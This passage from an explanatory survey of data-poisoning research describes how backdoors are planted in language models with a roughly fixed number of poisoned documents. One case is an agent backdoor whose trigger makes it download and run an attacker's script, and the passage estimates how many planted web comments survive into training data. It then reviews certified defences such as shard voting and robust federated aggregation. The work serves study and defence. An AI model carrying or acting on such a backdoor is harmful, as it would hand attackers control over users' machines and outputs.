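The formula they fitted to these results, for m poisoned examples in a dataset of n, is

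success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^m)

As m grows, the exponent 0.9^m shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Solving for m shows that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Making the dataset 100 times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number needed for 80 per cent success by about 17 per cent. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, and the one they fitted to the Pythia results does not include n.

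The training method mattered far more than the amount of data. With GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate to one sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. After the Llama model had trained on all the poisoned examples, training it on 100,000 clean ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

Other teams have found similar thresholds in fine-tuning. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, needed about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 161 runs, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, never installed a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data, but often succeeded from about 1,000. The number needed therefore varies a lot with the behaviour and the training method,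 but for a given attack it stays roughly constant as the clean data grow.

### A contamination fraction that tends to zero

These results can be stated in the terms of robust statistics, though Souly and colleagues don't use those terms. In the pretraining experiments, the item is a document, the total is the number N of documents in the training data, and the threshold is a perplexity rise of 50. The threshold breakdown point is then at most 250/N. If 250 documents remain enough as N grows, the breakdown point tends to zero.

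The breakdown point of the mean, 1/N, also tends to zero, but only because a single value can be arbitrarily large. If every value must lie between 0 and 10, clean data dilute the poison: overwriting 250 values out of a million can move the mean by at most 0.0025, and overwriting 250 out of a billion by at most a thousandth of that. Clean data may similarly reduce the general loss of quality from random poison, which Halder and colleagues describe as a function of the poison's share of the data.

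A trigger can avoid this dilution if clean documents don't contain it, because the attacker's contamination fraction is then 100 per cent among the documents that do. For example, a simple program might predict what follows a string by counting what followed it before, starting with a prior equal to 100 observations of ordinary text. After training on 250 poisoned documents, it would give gibberish a probability of 250/350, or 71 per cent, after the trigger. The number of other documents doesn't affect this probability, because none of them contains the trigger.

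A language model is much more complicated than this program, but a string that nobody else uses probably gives an attacker the same kind of advantage. If so, a trigger that is common in clean text should be harder to exploit, because its ordinary uses would increase as the data grew, and the attacker would again need to poison a share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number may also stay constant because larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

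A fixed percentage of the training data is a misleading budget for this backdoor attack. It makes large models look safer than they are, because the number of poisoned documents the attacker is assumed to need grows with the training data, while the number actually needed stays about the same. A safety guarantee stated as a percentage also covers different numbers of documents depending on the size of the dataset. Withstanding 0.0001 per cent of poisoned tokens would mean withstanding about 155 of the attack's documents in 260 billion tokens, but only 7 in 12 billion. Anyone who proves that a model resists poisoning should therefore state how many documents the proof covers.

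The figure of 250 is only an upper bound on the number of documents an attacker needs, as with any successful attack, and a better design might work with 100 or fewer. The experiments also don't show that 250 would be enough for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for other behaviours. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

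Post-training could also remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this by training their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But this training directly targeted the attacker's chosen behaviour, which real developers may not know.

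### Trading poison for a larger trigger

An attacker who can poison only a small share of the training data might compensate with a more conspicuous trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out this trade-off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data come from two classes, each normally distributed. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, moves each a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and relabels them as the other class. For each π, the budget curve gives the smallest α that achieves a chosen success rate.

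A linear classifier scores a point by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. Poisoning moves a share π of the training points by α, which shifts the weights along the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a new point, that point also moves by α, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα². To keep the same success rate with less poison, the attacker has to keep πα² constant, so α grows as π^(−1/2). For example, cutting π by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times larger.

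Neural networks can also learn new features from the data, such as a detector for the trigger. Seddik and Seddik represent this by adding the term (β/2)t² to the score, where t is the point's position along the trigger's direction. Training on the poisoned data makes the size of β proportional to πα². A point with the trigger has t close to α, so the extra term changes its score by an amount proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴. The attacker now has to keep πα⁴ constant, so α grows only as π^(−1/4). A hundredfold cut in π requires a trigger about 3.2 times larger.

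For example, suppose the centre of each cloud is 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so that a clean classifier is right 93 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent success rate, their formulas for small π give these trigger sizes, in standard deviations:

| Poisoned share of the class, π | Linear model | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

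In both cases the loss of accuracy on clean points is proportional to π², which is too small for a defender to notice when π is small.

Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on points drawn from normal distributions fitted to images. On the points based on handwritten digits, with π = 1 per cent and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with feature learning and 15 per cent without it. They also found that attacks on actual neural networks needed a smaller trigger when the networks learned features than when their features stayed fixed.

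They present the theory as a possible explanation for the constant count that Souly and colleagues found, but as it stands, the theory doesn't explain it. If m of the n points in a class are poisoned, then π = m/n. For a trigger of fixed size, both formulas require a fixed π, so m has to grow in proportion to n. The theory therefore predicts a fixed share of poisoned points, which the experiments contradict.

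To keep m constant as n grows, the attacker would have to enlarge the trigger in proportion to n^(1/4). From the 600-million- to the 13-billion-parameter model, the data grew almost 22-fold, so the trigger should have needed to be about 2.2 times larger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. For m to stay constant with a fixed trigger, the exponent of n would have to be zero, and feature learning only lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4.

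The theory could fit the experiments if larger models respond more strongly to the same trigger, which would effectively increase α, but Seddik and Seddik don't show that they do. Their formulas assume unlimited data, and their experiments with fitted distributions always used 10,000 training points, so they didn't test what happens as a dataset grows. The theory is more convincing as a warning that linear estimates overstate how much an attacker has to do, just as the straight-line estimate understates the damage to a median.

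### An agent that runs the attacker's command

A backdoor in an agent could do more harm than one that produces gibberish, because it could give an attacker control of someone's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant one in an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the agent encounters the trigger, it is supposed to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then post-trained them on clean examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results.

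The backdoors had two kinds of trigger. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already be on the victim's machine. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as change logs and forum answers, that described the command as the normal response to the trigger. Transcripts of an assistant obeying the trigger were much less effective.

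With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens, the prose gave these results after post-training, averaged over three runs:

| Parameters | Success with file path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9 per cent of the time with the file path and 1.8 per cent with the rare string. If every prompt had a 1.8 per cent chance on each attempt, about 44 per cent of prompts would succeed within 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5 per cent, so some prompts must trigger the command much more often than others.

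The file path may seem more effective than it is, because Hu and colleagues tested it in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is a natural step. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything.

With less poison, the backdoor rarely appeared. Hu and colleagues tested lower rates on the largest model with the rare string, using one run for each. Success within 32 attempts fell from 20 per cent when 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poisoned to 0.8 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent and 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent. The last two results are probably out of order because of chance. In tests with 250 poisoned documents, the command never appeared after post-training, either in the two smaller models with both triggers or in the largest with the file path.

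This doesn't refute the earlier result, partly because the documents were much shorter. The 0.0005 per cent run used 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 tokens in total. At that length, 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. The run with 2,500 documents is the closer match in tokens, and its 1.4 per cent success rate suggests that this behaviour needs far more poison, at least if it has to survive post-training.

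It is still unclear whether agentic backdoors need a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. In single runs with the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0.6 per cent in the smallest model (15 billion training tokens), 20.8 per cent in the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8 per cent in the largest (100 billion). The rates should have been similar if the number mattered, and highest in the smallest dataset if the share did. Chance could easily hide either pattern, since three otherwise identical runs of the middle model with the file path had success rates ranging from 24 to 84 per cent.

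### How much planted text survives

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get it there through websites, crawlers and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if the attacker posted comments on web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

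P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments with poison in the archived pages, without posting anything online. Text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments. Simple rules about length and repetition then passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of what remained, so 5.5 per cent passed all three. Multiplying 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent gives about 0.13 per cent, the estimated share of pages on which a poisoned comment would reach the training data.

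At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Most of the 186,000 have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times, which a program could do. The true number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues didn't test whether real sites would block or delete the comments.

The comparison also depends on counting each comment as a whole poisoned document. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the number of tokens matters instead, matching the 420,000 in the gibberish experiments would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 200,000 posts. Gibberish might not survive at all if developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

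They also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They used about 40 tokens of training data per parameter, so the same share of poison meant more poisoned tokens for a larger model. Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects on two of the models, although the share was ten times smaller for the larger one. For the smallest model, poison made up 0.01 per cent of the data, or about 260,000 tokens, and raised the preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points. For a model with 709 million parameters, it made up 0.001 per cent, or about 284,000 tokens, and raised the preference by 11.1 points.

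Another pair of models matches less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference by 16.0 points in a model with 150 million parameters, while 520,000 raised it by 11.2 points in the largest model. Still, the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more here than their share of the training data, even without a trigger. But the test questions had the same chat format as the poison, so the format itself may have acted as a trigger.

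Most of the effect disappeared after post-training, especially in larger models. In the largest, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent raised the preference by 19.0 points before post-training and 2.6 points after. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors survived better in larger models. The behaviours, training methods and model sizes all differed between the studies, so neither result shows what would happen in a much larger model.

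Developers could block this route by removing comments from web pages before training. That would reduce the number of documents an attacker can plant, but not the number needed for a backdoor. Attackers also have other routes, such as editing Wikipedia. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in earlier work that well-timed edits could alter 6.5 per cent of the English Wikipedia text that ends up in training data.

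## Certificates from models trained on separate shards

An attack that planted a backdoor in pretraining with 250 documents gives an upper bound on how many an attacker needs. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every possible set of planted examples. The best-known proofs rely on changing training so that each example can affect only a small part of the system.

### One example, one vote

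In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts called shards, train one model on each shard, and let the models vote on every answer. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a shard. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of shards and use the remainder. The assignment depends only on the example, so planting one image can't move other images to different shards. They also fix the order of the data and the random seed, so an unchanged shard always produces the same model.

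Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one model, and so at most one vote. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single planted example gives the attacker complete control of that vote. The attacker does the most damage by moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, k changes cannot overturn it.

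Suppose 100 models vote on an answer and the totals are 60, 25, 10 and 5. Each changed vote can cut the lead of 35 by at most 2, so the winning answer stays the same if any 17 votes change. After 17 changes the vote could be as close as 43 to 42, and an eighteenth could make it 42 to 43.

A change here means one insertion or one deletion. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different shards and so affect two models. An attacker who rewrites examples may therefore need only nine rewrites to overturn this vote, while one who adds new examples needs at least 18.

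The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use the rule. If the data contain up to 17 planted examples, a lead of 35 means the models would have given the same answer without them. The guarantee also covers backdoors, since a prompt with a trigger is another input. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this assumes that the trigger doesn't already cause models trained on clean data to give the wrong answer.

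Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
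| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More shards mean more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. With 1,000 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 photographs and classifies only 23 per cent of the test set correctly, so large leads in the vote are rare. Digits, by contrast, can be learned from a few dozen examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases the trade-off somewhat by using each example in several overlapping training sets.

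### Certifying generated text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the leading token wins by 41 votes at the first position and by 35 at the second. An attacker who changes the first token makes every model continue from different text, so the 35-vote lead no longer applies.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by having all the models vote on each token and then continue from the winner. If the winners at the first three positions lead by 41, 35 and 21 votes, they stay the same under any 20, 17 and 10 changes respectively, provided each vote starts from the same text. Any 10 changes leave the first token the same, so the second vote starts from the same text as before. The second token then also stays the same,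 and so does the text for the third vote. All three tokens therefore stay the same under any 10 changes, the smallest of the three figures.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no attack within the budget can change any token. This is stricter than necessary for most text. Cleaning advice can begin with either "You should" or "To clean", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. They therefore also define validity, which means that an attacker within the budget can't force a given harmful output. They certify validity with their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation.

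In the example with 100 models, suppose the token with 5 votes is the harmful one. The attacker does best by taking votes from the leader. After x changes the harmful token has 5 + x votes and the leader has 60 − x, so the attacker needs

5 + x > 60 − x

which means at least 28 changes, giving 33 votes to 32. The original answer is only safe against 17 changes, but this particular harmful answer is impossible with 27.

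The gap is wider when harmless answers split the vote. If the totals are 40, 38, 12 and 10, one or two changes can replace the leader. To make the 10-vote token win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the top two tokens. This takes 20 changes, after which the attacker's token has 30 votes and the top two have 29 each.

The formula printed in Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm gives 33 for the first example. This is the harmful token's final vote count, which equals the number of changes only when the token starts with no votes. If some models already favour the harmful token, any validity figure calculated from the printed formula would be too high.

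The method certifies a whole harmful sentence one token at a time. At each position, it gives the models the preceding tokens and counts the changes needed to make the sentence's next token win. The smallest of these counts is the guarantee. This is safe but overcautious, because an attacker has to win every position with the same poisoned data and so needs at least the largest count. A bigger weakness is that someone has to write down the harmful text in advance, and a paraphrase of the same bad advice needs its own certificate.

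### Tool calls and preference training

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment is on agents that call outside tools, for example to transfer money. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each shard. For each request, they treated every call other than the one chosen as harmful. In the median case, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes to the training set, equal to 0.5 per cent of its examples, to force one of these calls. That is several times the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning, though the model and task were different. If the attacker rewrites examples instead of adding them, the guarantee may cover only half as many examples.

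A median of 249 means that nearly all 500 models chose the same tool. The vote picked the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate only guarantees that poisoning won't change the answer, so a wrong answer can be certified as strongly as a right one.

The main drawback is the computation needed for each prediction. One model answered in 0.3 seconds, while running all 500 in turn on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring the time back down but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest of the computation, made the system about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54 per cent and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

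The results are weaker for preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset of such pairs into 20 shards and trained versions of three open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With 20 votes, a certificate can cover at most nine changes, since covering nine requires 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 votes and covering ten would require 21.

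Their best method for stability adds a run-off between the two leading tokens. On average, it certified about the first eight tokens of an answer against one change, three to five tokens against five changes, and only about one token against nine. The "8-token stability" figure therefore applies only to a single planted example.

Validity held up better. With one change allowed, the attacker couldn't force the first token of the harmful answer in any test. With nine, the share of prompts with this guarantee fell to between 26 and 55 per cent, depending on the model. It stayed above 92 per cent when the attacker had to use one set of planted examples against a batch of 100 prompts. But that figure is an average over the batch, so it offers little assurance to someone whose own prompt is the target.

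They also ran an actual attack, which poisoned about 10 per cent of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In every case, the attack succeeded less often against the 20-model vote than against a single model. The two largest success rates fell from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent and from 47.0 to 1.9 per cent.

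The certificates don't explain this improvement, because an attacker with 10 per cent of the data can poison every shard. Training on shards may have weakened the backdoor in each model before the vote. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 shard models for 250, so each shard model trained on about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, that alone would weaken the attack. Results for a single model trained on one shard would have shown how much the vote added, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report any.

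### Never more than half the shards

Suppose all S models agree. After x changes the original answer has S − x votes and the attacker's answer has x, so the attacker has at least a tie once x reaches S/2. A lead of 2k + 1 is impossible if k is S/2 or more. (A tie-break that favours the original answer can gain one change at most.)

With N training examples, the certified share is therefore below S/(2N), which is one divided by twice the number of examples per shard. With 100 examples per shard, the certified share cannot exceed 0.5 per cent of the data, so the tool-calling experiment was already at the limit. If the dataset grew to 5 million examples and the developer kept 500 shards, the certified share would fall below 0.005 per cent.

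A shrinking share isn't necessarily a problem, though, because the certified number of examples would stay the same, and that number is what matters against backdoors like the 250-document one. Each model would also have more data to learn from, so the vote would become more accurate. But the developer can't raise the certified number without adding more models.

That means pretraining with this method would require much smaller models. To certify anything against 250 planted documents, a developer needs at least 501 shards, and with exactly 501, all the models have to agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them gives each about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, so the developer would have to replace one 13-billion-parameter model with 501 models that are each 500 times smaller.

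Ghitu and Wicker avoid this problem by fine-tuning the same pretrained model separately on each shard. Their guarantee therefore covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor planted in pretraining would be in all 500 models and could decide every vote.

### Certificates that use more than votes

The limit of S/2 comes from assuming that one bad example is enough to control a model. For some models, researchers can calculate how many it takes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attacker who can change the labels of training images but not the images themselves.

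The certificate relies on a theoretical result that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a much simpler model. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and strong enough regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely the model fits the data), the prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on how similar each training image is to the test image, and the attacker can't change them. Suppose five labels contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping one of the 3s leaves a total of 3, and flipping both leaves −3. No single flip changes the prediction, but some pairs of flips do. The influence of each label is exact here, as it was for the mean.

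The certificate for a vote among several such models is found by calculating how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, then finding the combination that changes the outcome with the fewest flips. On CIFAR-10, ten shards certified a median of 219 flips, whereas counting votes alone could never certify more than five. Using 1,000 shards lowered the median to 173. In another test, a single network trained on all the data kept some of its certificates up to 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels. Levine and Feizi's version for label flips certified nothing beyond 500.

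So splitting the data makes the proof easier but can make the system less robust. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the attacker can't add text or alter an example's content. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used image features learned beforehand from unlabelled pictures, which they assume are clean.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows an ordinary training run, without an ensemble, and calculates after each step a range for every parameter that includes every value an attacker could have produced. If all models within the final ranges give the same answer, that answer is certified. The method is limited because the ranges keep widening. Suppose a model with one parameter trains on four examples, each of which can push the parameter by at most 1 in either direction before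 averaging, and each step is 0.1 times the average push. An attacker who controls one example widens the range by at least 0.05 per step, so after 100 steps a simple calculation gives a range at least 5 wide. The true range may be much smaller, because later training often corrects earlier errors. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that such bounds become useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

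*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this looseness by finding a certificate for ordinary training whenever one exists. However, exact methods can be very slow. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method for label flips could handle only a few hundred training examples.

A classifier that learns from only a handful of examples can use robust statistics directly. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained model that matches images with text. To classify a new picture, the researchers measure its distance from each labelled example and take a trimmed mean for each class, dropping the largest and smallest distances and averaging the rest. For the whole numbers 2 to 10, dropping two at each end leaves an average of 6, and an attacker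 who replaces two numbers can raise it only to 8. Because the shift is limited, the researchers can prove when it is too small to change the predicted class. On one set of photographs, 92 per cent of predictions were correct and certified against three poisoned examples, compared with 70 per cent for an earlier method that used no text.

### A count and a distance in one certificate

All these attackers can change the examples or labels they control in any way. Some real attackers have to keep their changes small to avoid notice, and a certificate can be designed to make use of that restriction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four separate limits on the attacker: how many training examples may change, how far each may move, how far each label may change, and how far the test input may move.

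Their defence trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with random noise added. Sampling keeps most poisoned examples out of any one model's training data, and the noise hides small changes in the ones that get in. For example, suppose each model draws 100 examples from a dataset in which one in a thousand is poisoned. About 9.5 per cent of models then see any poison. If poisoned examples can contain anything, the attacker might change the votes of all these models. But if the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the attacker can move each example by at most some ℓ2 distance, one of Rose and Oprea's bounds gives these figures:

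| Largest distance per poisoned example | Largest share of votes the attacker can change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| no limit | 9.5% |

The distance limit therefore helps only when it is strict. On MNIST with this amount of noise, Rose and Oprea also found that the certificate at a distance of 2 was almost the same as with no limit. On a greyscale image, a distance of 2 equals turning four black pixels white. More noise would hide larger changes but would also make the images harder to learn from. The method also takes a lot of computation, as Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

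### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Better proofs can only reveal robustness that a system already has. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ask how robust any system could be. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner can get a particular test input right. They conjecture that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They assume the attacker knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples.

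The reasoning starts from two possible worlds in which the test input has different right answers and the data differ in a share δ of examples. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make data from one world look like data from the other by altering about δN of the N training examples. A task that needs n examples can therefore be poisoned by altering about N/n training examples, so tasks that need more data are easier to poison.

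Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simple kinds of task. In one, the learner must memorise unrelated facts, such as the phone numbers of 1,000 people. It needs roughly 1,000 records for a good chance that any particular person's number is among them. In a dataset of a million records, each person appears about 1,000 times, so an attacker who falsifies most of one person's records, fewer than 1,000 in all, can change the number the learner learns for that person.

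If the conjecture is true, voting over shards is close to the best possible defence. When each shard holds n examples, just enough for the best learner to succeed, the vote can tolerate a number of changes proportional to the number of shards, N/n. Improving the defence then means finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on altered copies of each image, such as rotated or recoloured versions. This doubled the number of certified changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

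The conjecture allows much stronger defences for some questions than for others. If a language model could learn to answer a question from a thousandth of its training data, a good defence might tolerate a number of poisoned documents that grows with the dataset. By contrast, a roughly constant number was enough to backdoor ordinary models. If the model needs nearly all the data to learn the answer, n is close to N, and a few poisoned documents might defeat any defence.

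The conjecture concerns one chosen input at a time. As *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues, it may overstate the danger from an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, because the training examples that make the model wrong on one input may not affect its answer on another.

There are also proved limits for attacks on a chosen input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the test input and its label before altering a share η of the training data. The limits depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Earlier work showed that when some classifier in the family is perfect, the lowest error anyone can guarantee is proportional to dη. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that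 when none is perfect, the extra error caused by poisoning is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.01 per cent, dη is 0.1 per cent and √(dη) is about 3 per cent. Collecting more data doesn't lower either figure as long as the attacker controls the same share.

In the second case, the learner must also make some choices at random. Suppose 10,000 training labels come from tosses of a fair coin, and the learner always predicts the more common label. The counts of heads and tails are usually close enough that changing 1 per cent of the labels can reverse the majority, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the learner wrong about 95 per cent of the time or more. A learner that picked heads or tails at random would be wrong only half the time. Deep Partition Aggregation makes no random choices when it votes, so it can't avoid this kind of failure. Its certificates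 remain correct, but on such data the lead in votes would usually be too small to certify many changes.

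## Learning from many contributors, some of them hostile

Levine and Feizi's vote over shards starts with one pooled dataset, which the developer then splits. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners, called workers, keep their own records instead of pooling them. A server sends the current parameters to every worker, each worker computes the gradient of the loss on its own data, and the server averages the gradients to adjust the parameters. An attacker here controls whole workers, so the item is a worker and the total is the number of workers. A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice.

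### One worker can steer an average

Suppose nine workers train a model, and for one parameter the eight honest ones send the gradients 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. An attacker who controls the ninth sends −494. The average is now −50, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker can make the average of n gradients equal any chosen value U by sending nU minus the sum of the honest gradients. Using a weighted average with fixed weights doesn't prevent this unless the hostile worker's weight happens to be zero. The breakdown point is 1/n, as it is for any mean.

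In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two replacements for the average, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. In the example, the median is 5. The trimmed mean, which here drops the lowest value (−494) and the highest (9) and averages the rest, is also 5. Both are close to the honest average of 5.5.

A server could instead choose the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to the others, but two hostile workers can defeat this rule. Suppose seven honest workers send the numbers 2 through 8, one hostile worker sends 1000, and the other sends 129.4, the average of all nine. The average of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 129.4. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids this by measuring each gradient's distance only to its nearest neighbours.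 With nine workers, two of them hostile, it uses the five nearest and picks 4, 5 or 6.

When all honest workers draw their data from the same source, hostile ones can do little damage. If each worker has k examples and a share α of the n workers is hostile, Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean's error is of order

α/√k + 1/√(nk)

for bowl-shaped losses, ignoring the number of parameters and logarithmic factors. No method can do better. With 100 workers, 10,000 examples each and 10 per cent of workers hostile, both terms are 0.001, so the attack roughly doubles an error that would exist anyway. More data per worker shrinks both terms, because honest gradients then agree more closely and a false one has less room to hide.

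### Honest disagreement gives attackers cover

Real contributors' data differ by more than sampling noise, since one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly pensioners. A rule's robustness coefficient κ is the smallest number for which its squared error never exceeds κ times the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f) when f of n contributors are hostile. This bound is 1/8 when one contributor in ten is hostile and 2 when four in ten are. Even the best rule's worst-case error therefore grows as the honest contributors' gradients differ more.

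Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what this does to the breakdown point. Write gᵢ for the gradient of honest worker i and ḡ for the honest average. They assume that, at every setting of the parameters,

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

ḡ is zero at the model that is best for the honest workers as a group, and G limits how much they can still disagree there. B limits how fast that disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point and ḡ gets longer.

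Leave G out for a moment. The squared error of a robust rule can then be as large as κB²‖ḡ‖². Once κB² reaches 1, the error can be as long as the honest gradient itself and cancel it, so training can stall anywhere. Putting the best possible κ, f/(n − 2f), into the condition κB² < 1 gives

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can tolerate a larger share for every problem that meets their assumption. (Known rules fall somewhat short of it, because their κ is larger than the ideal.)

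| B | Breakdown point | Hostile workers needed among 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 30 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 10 |

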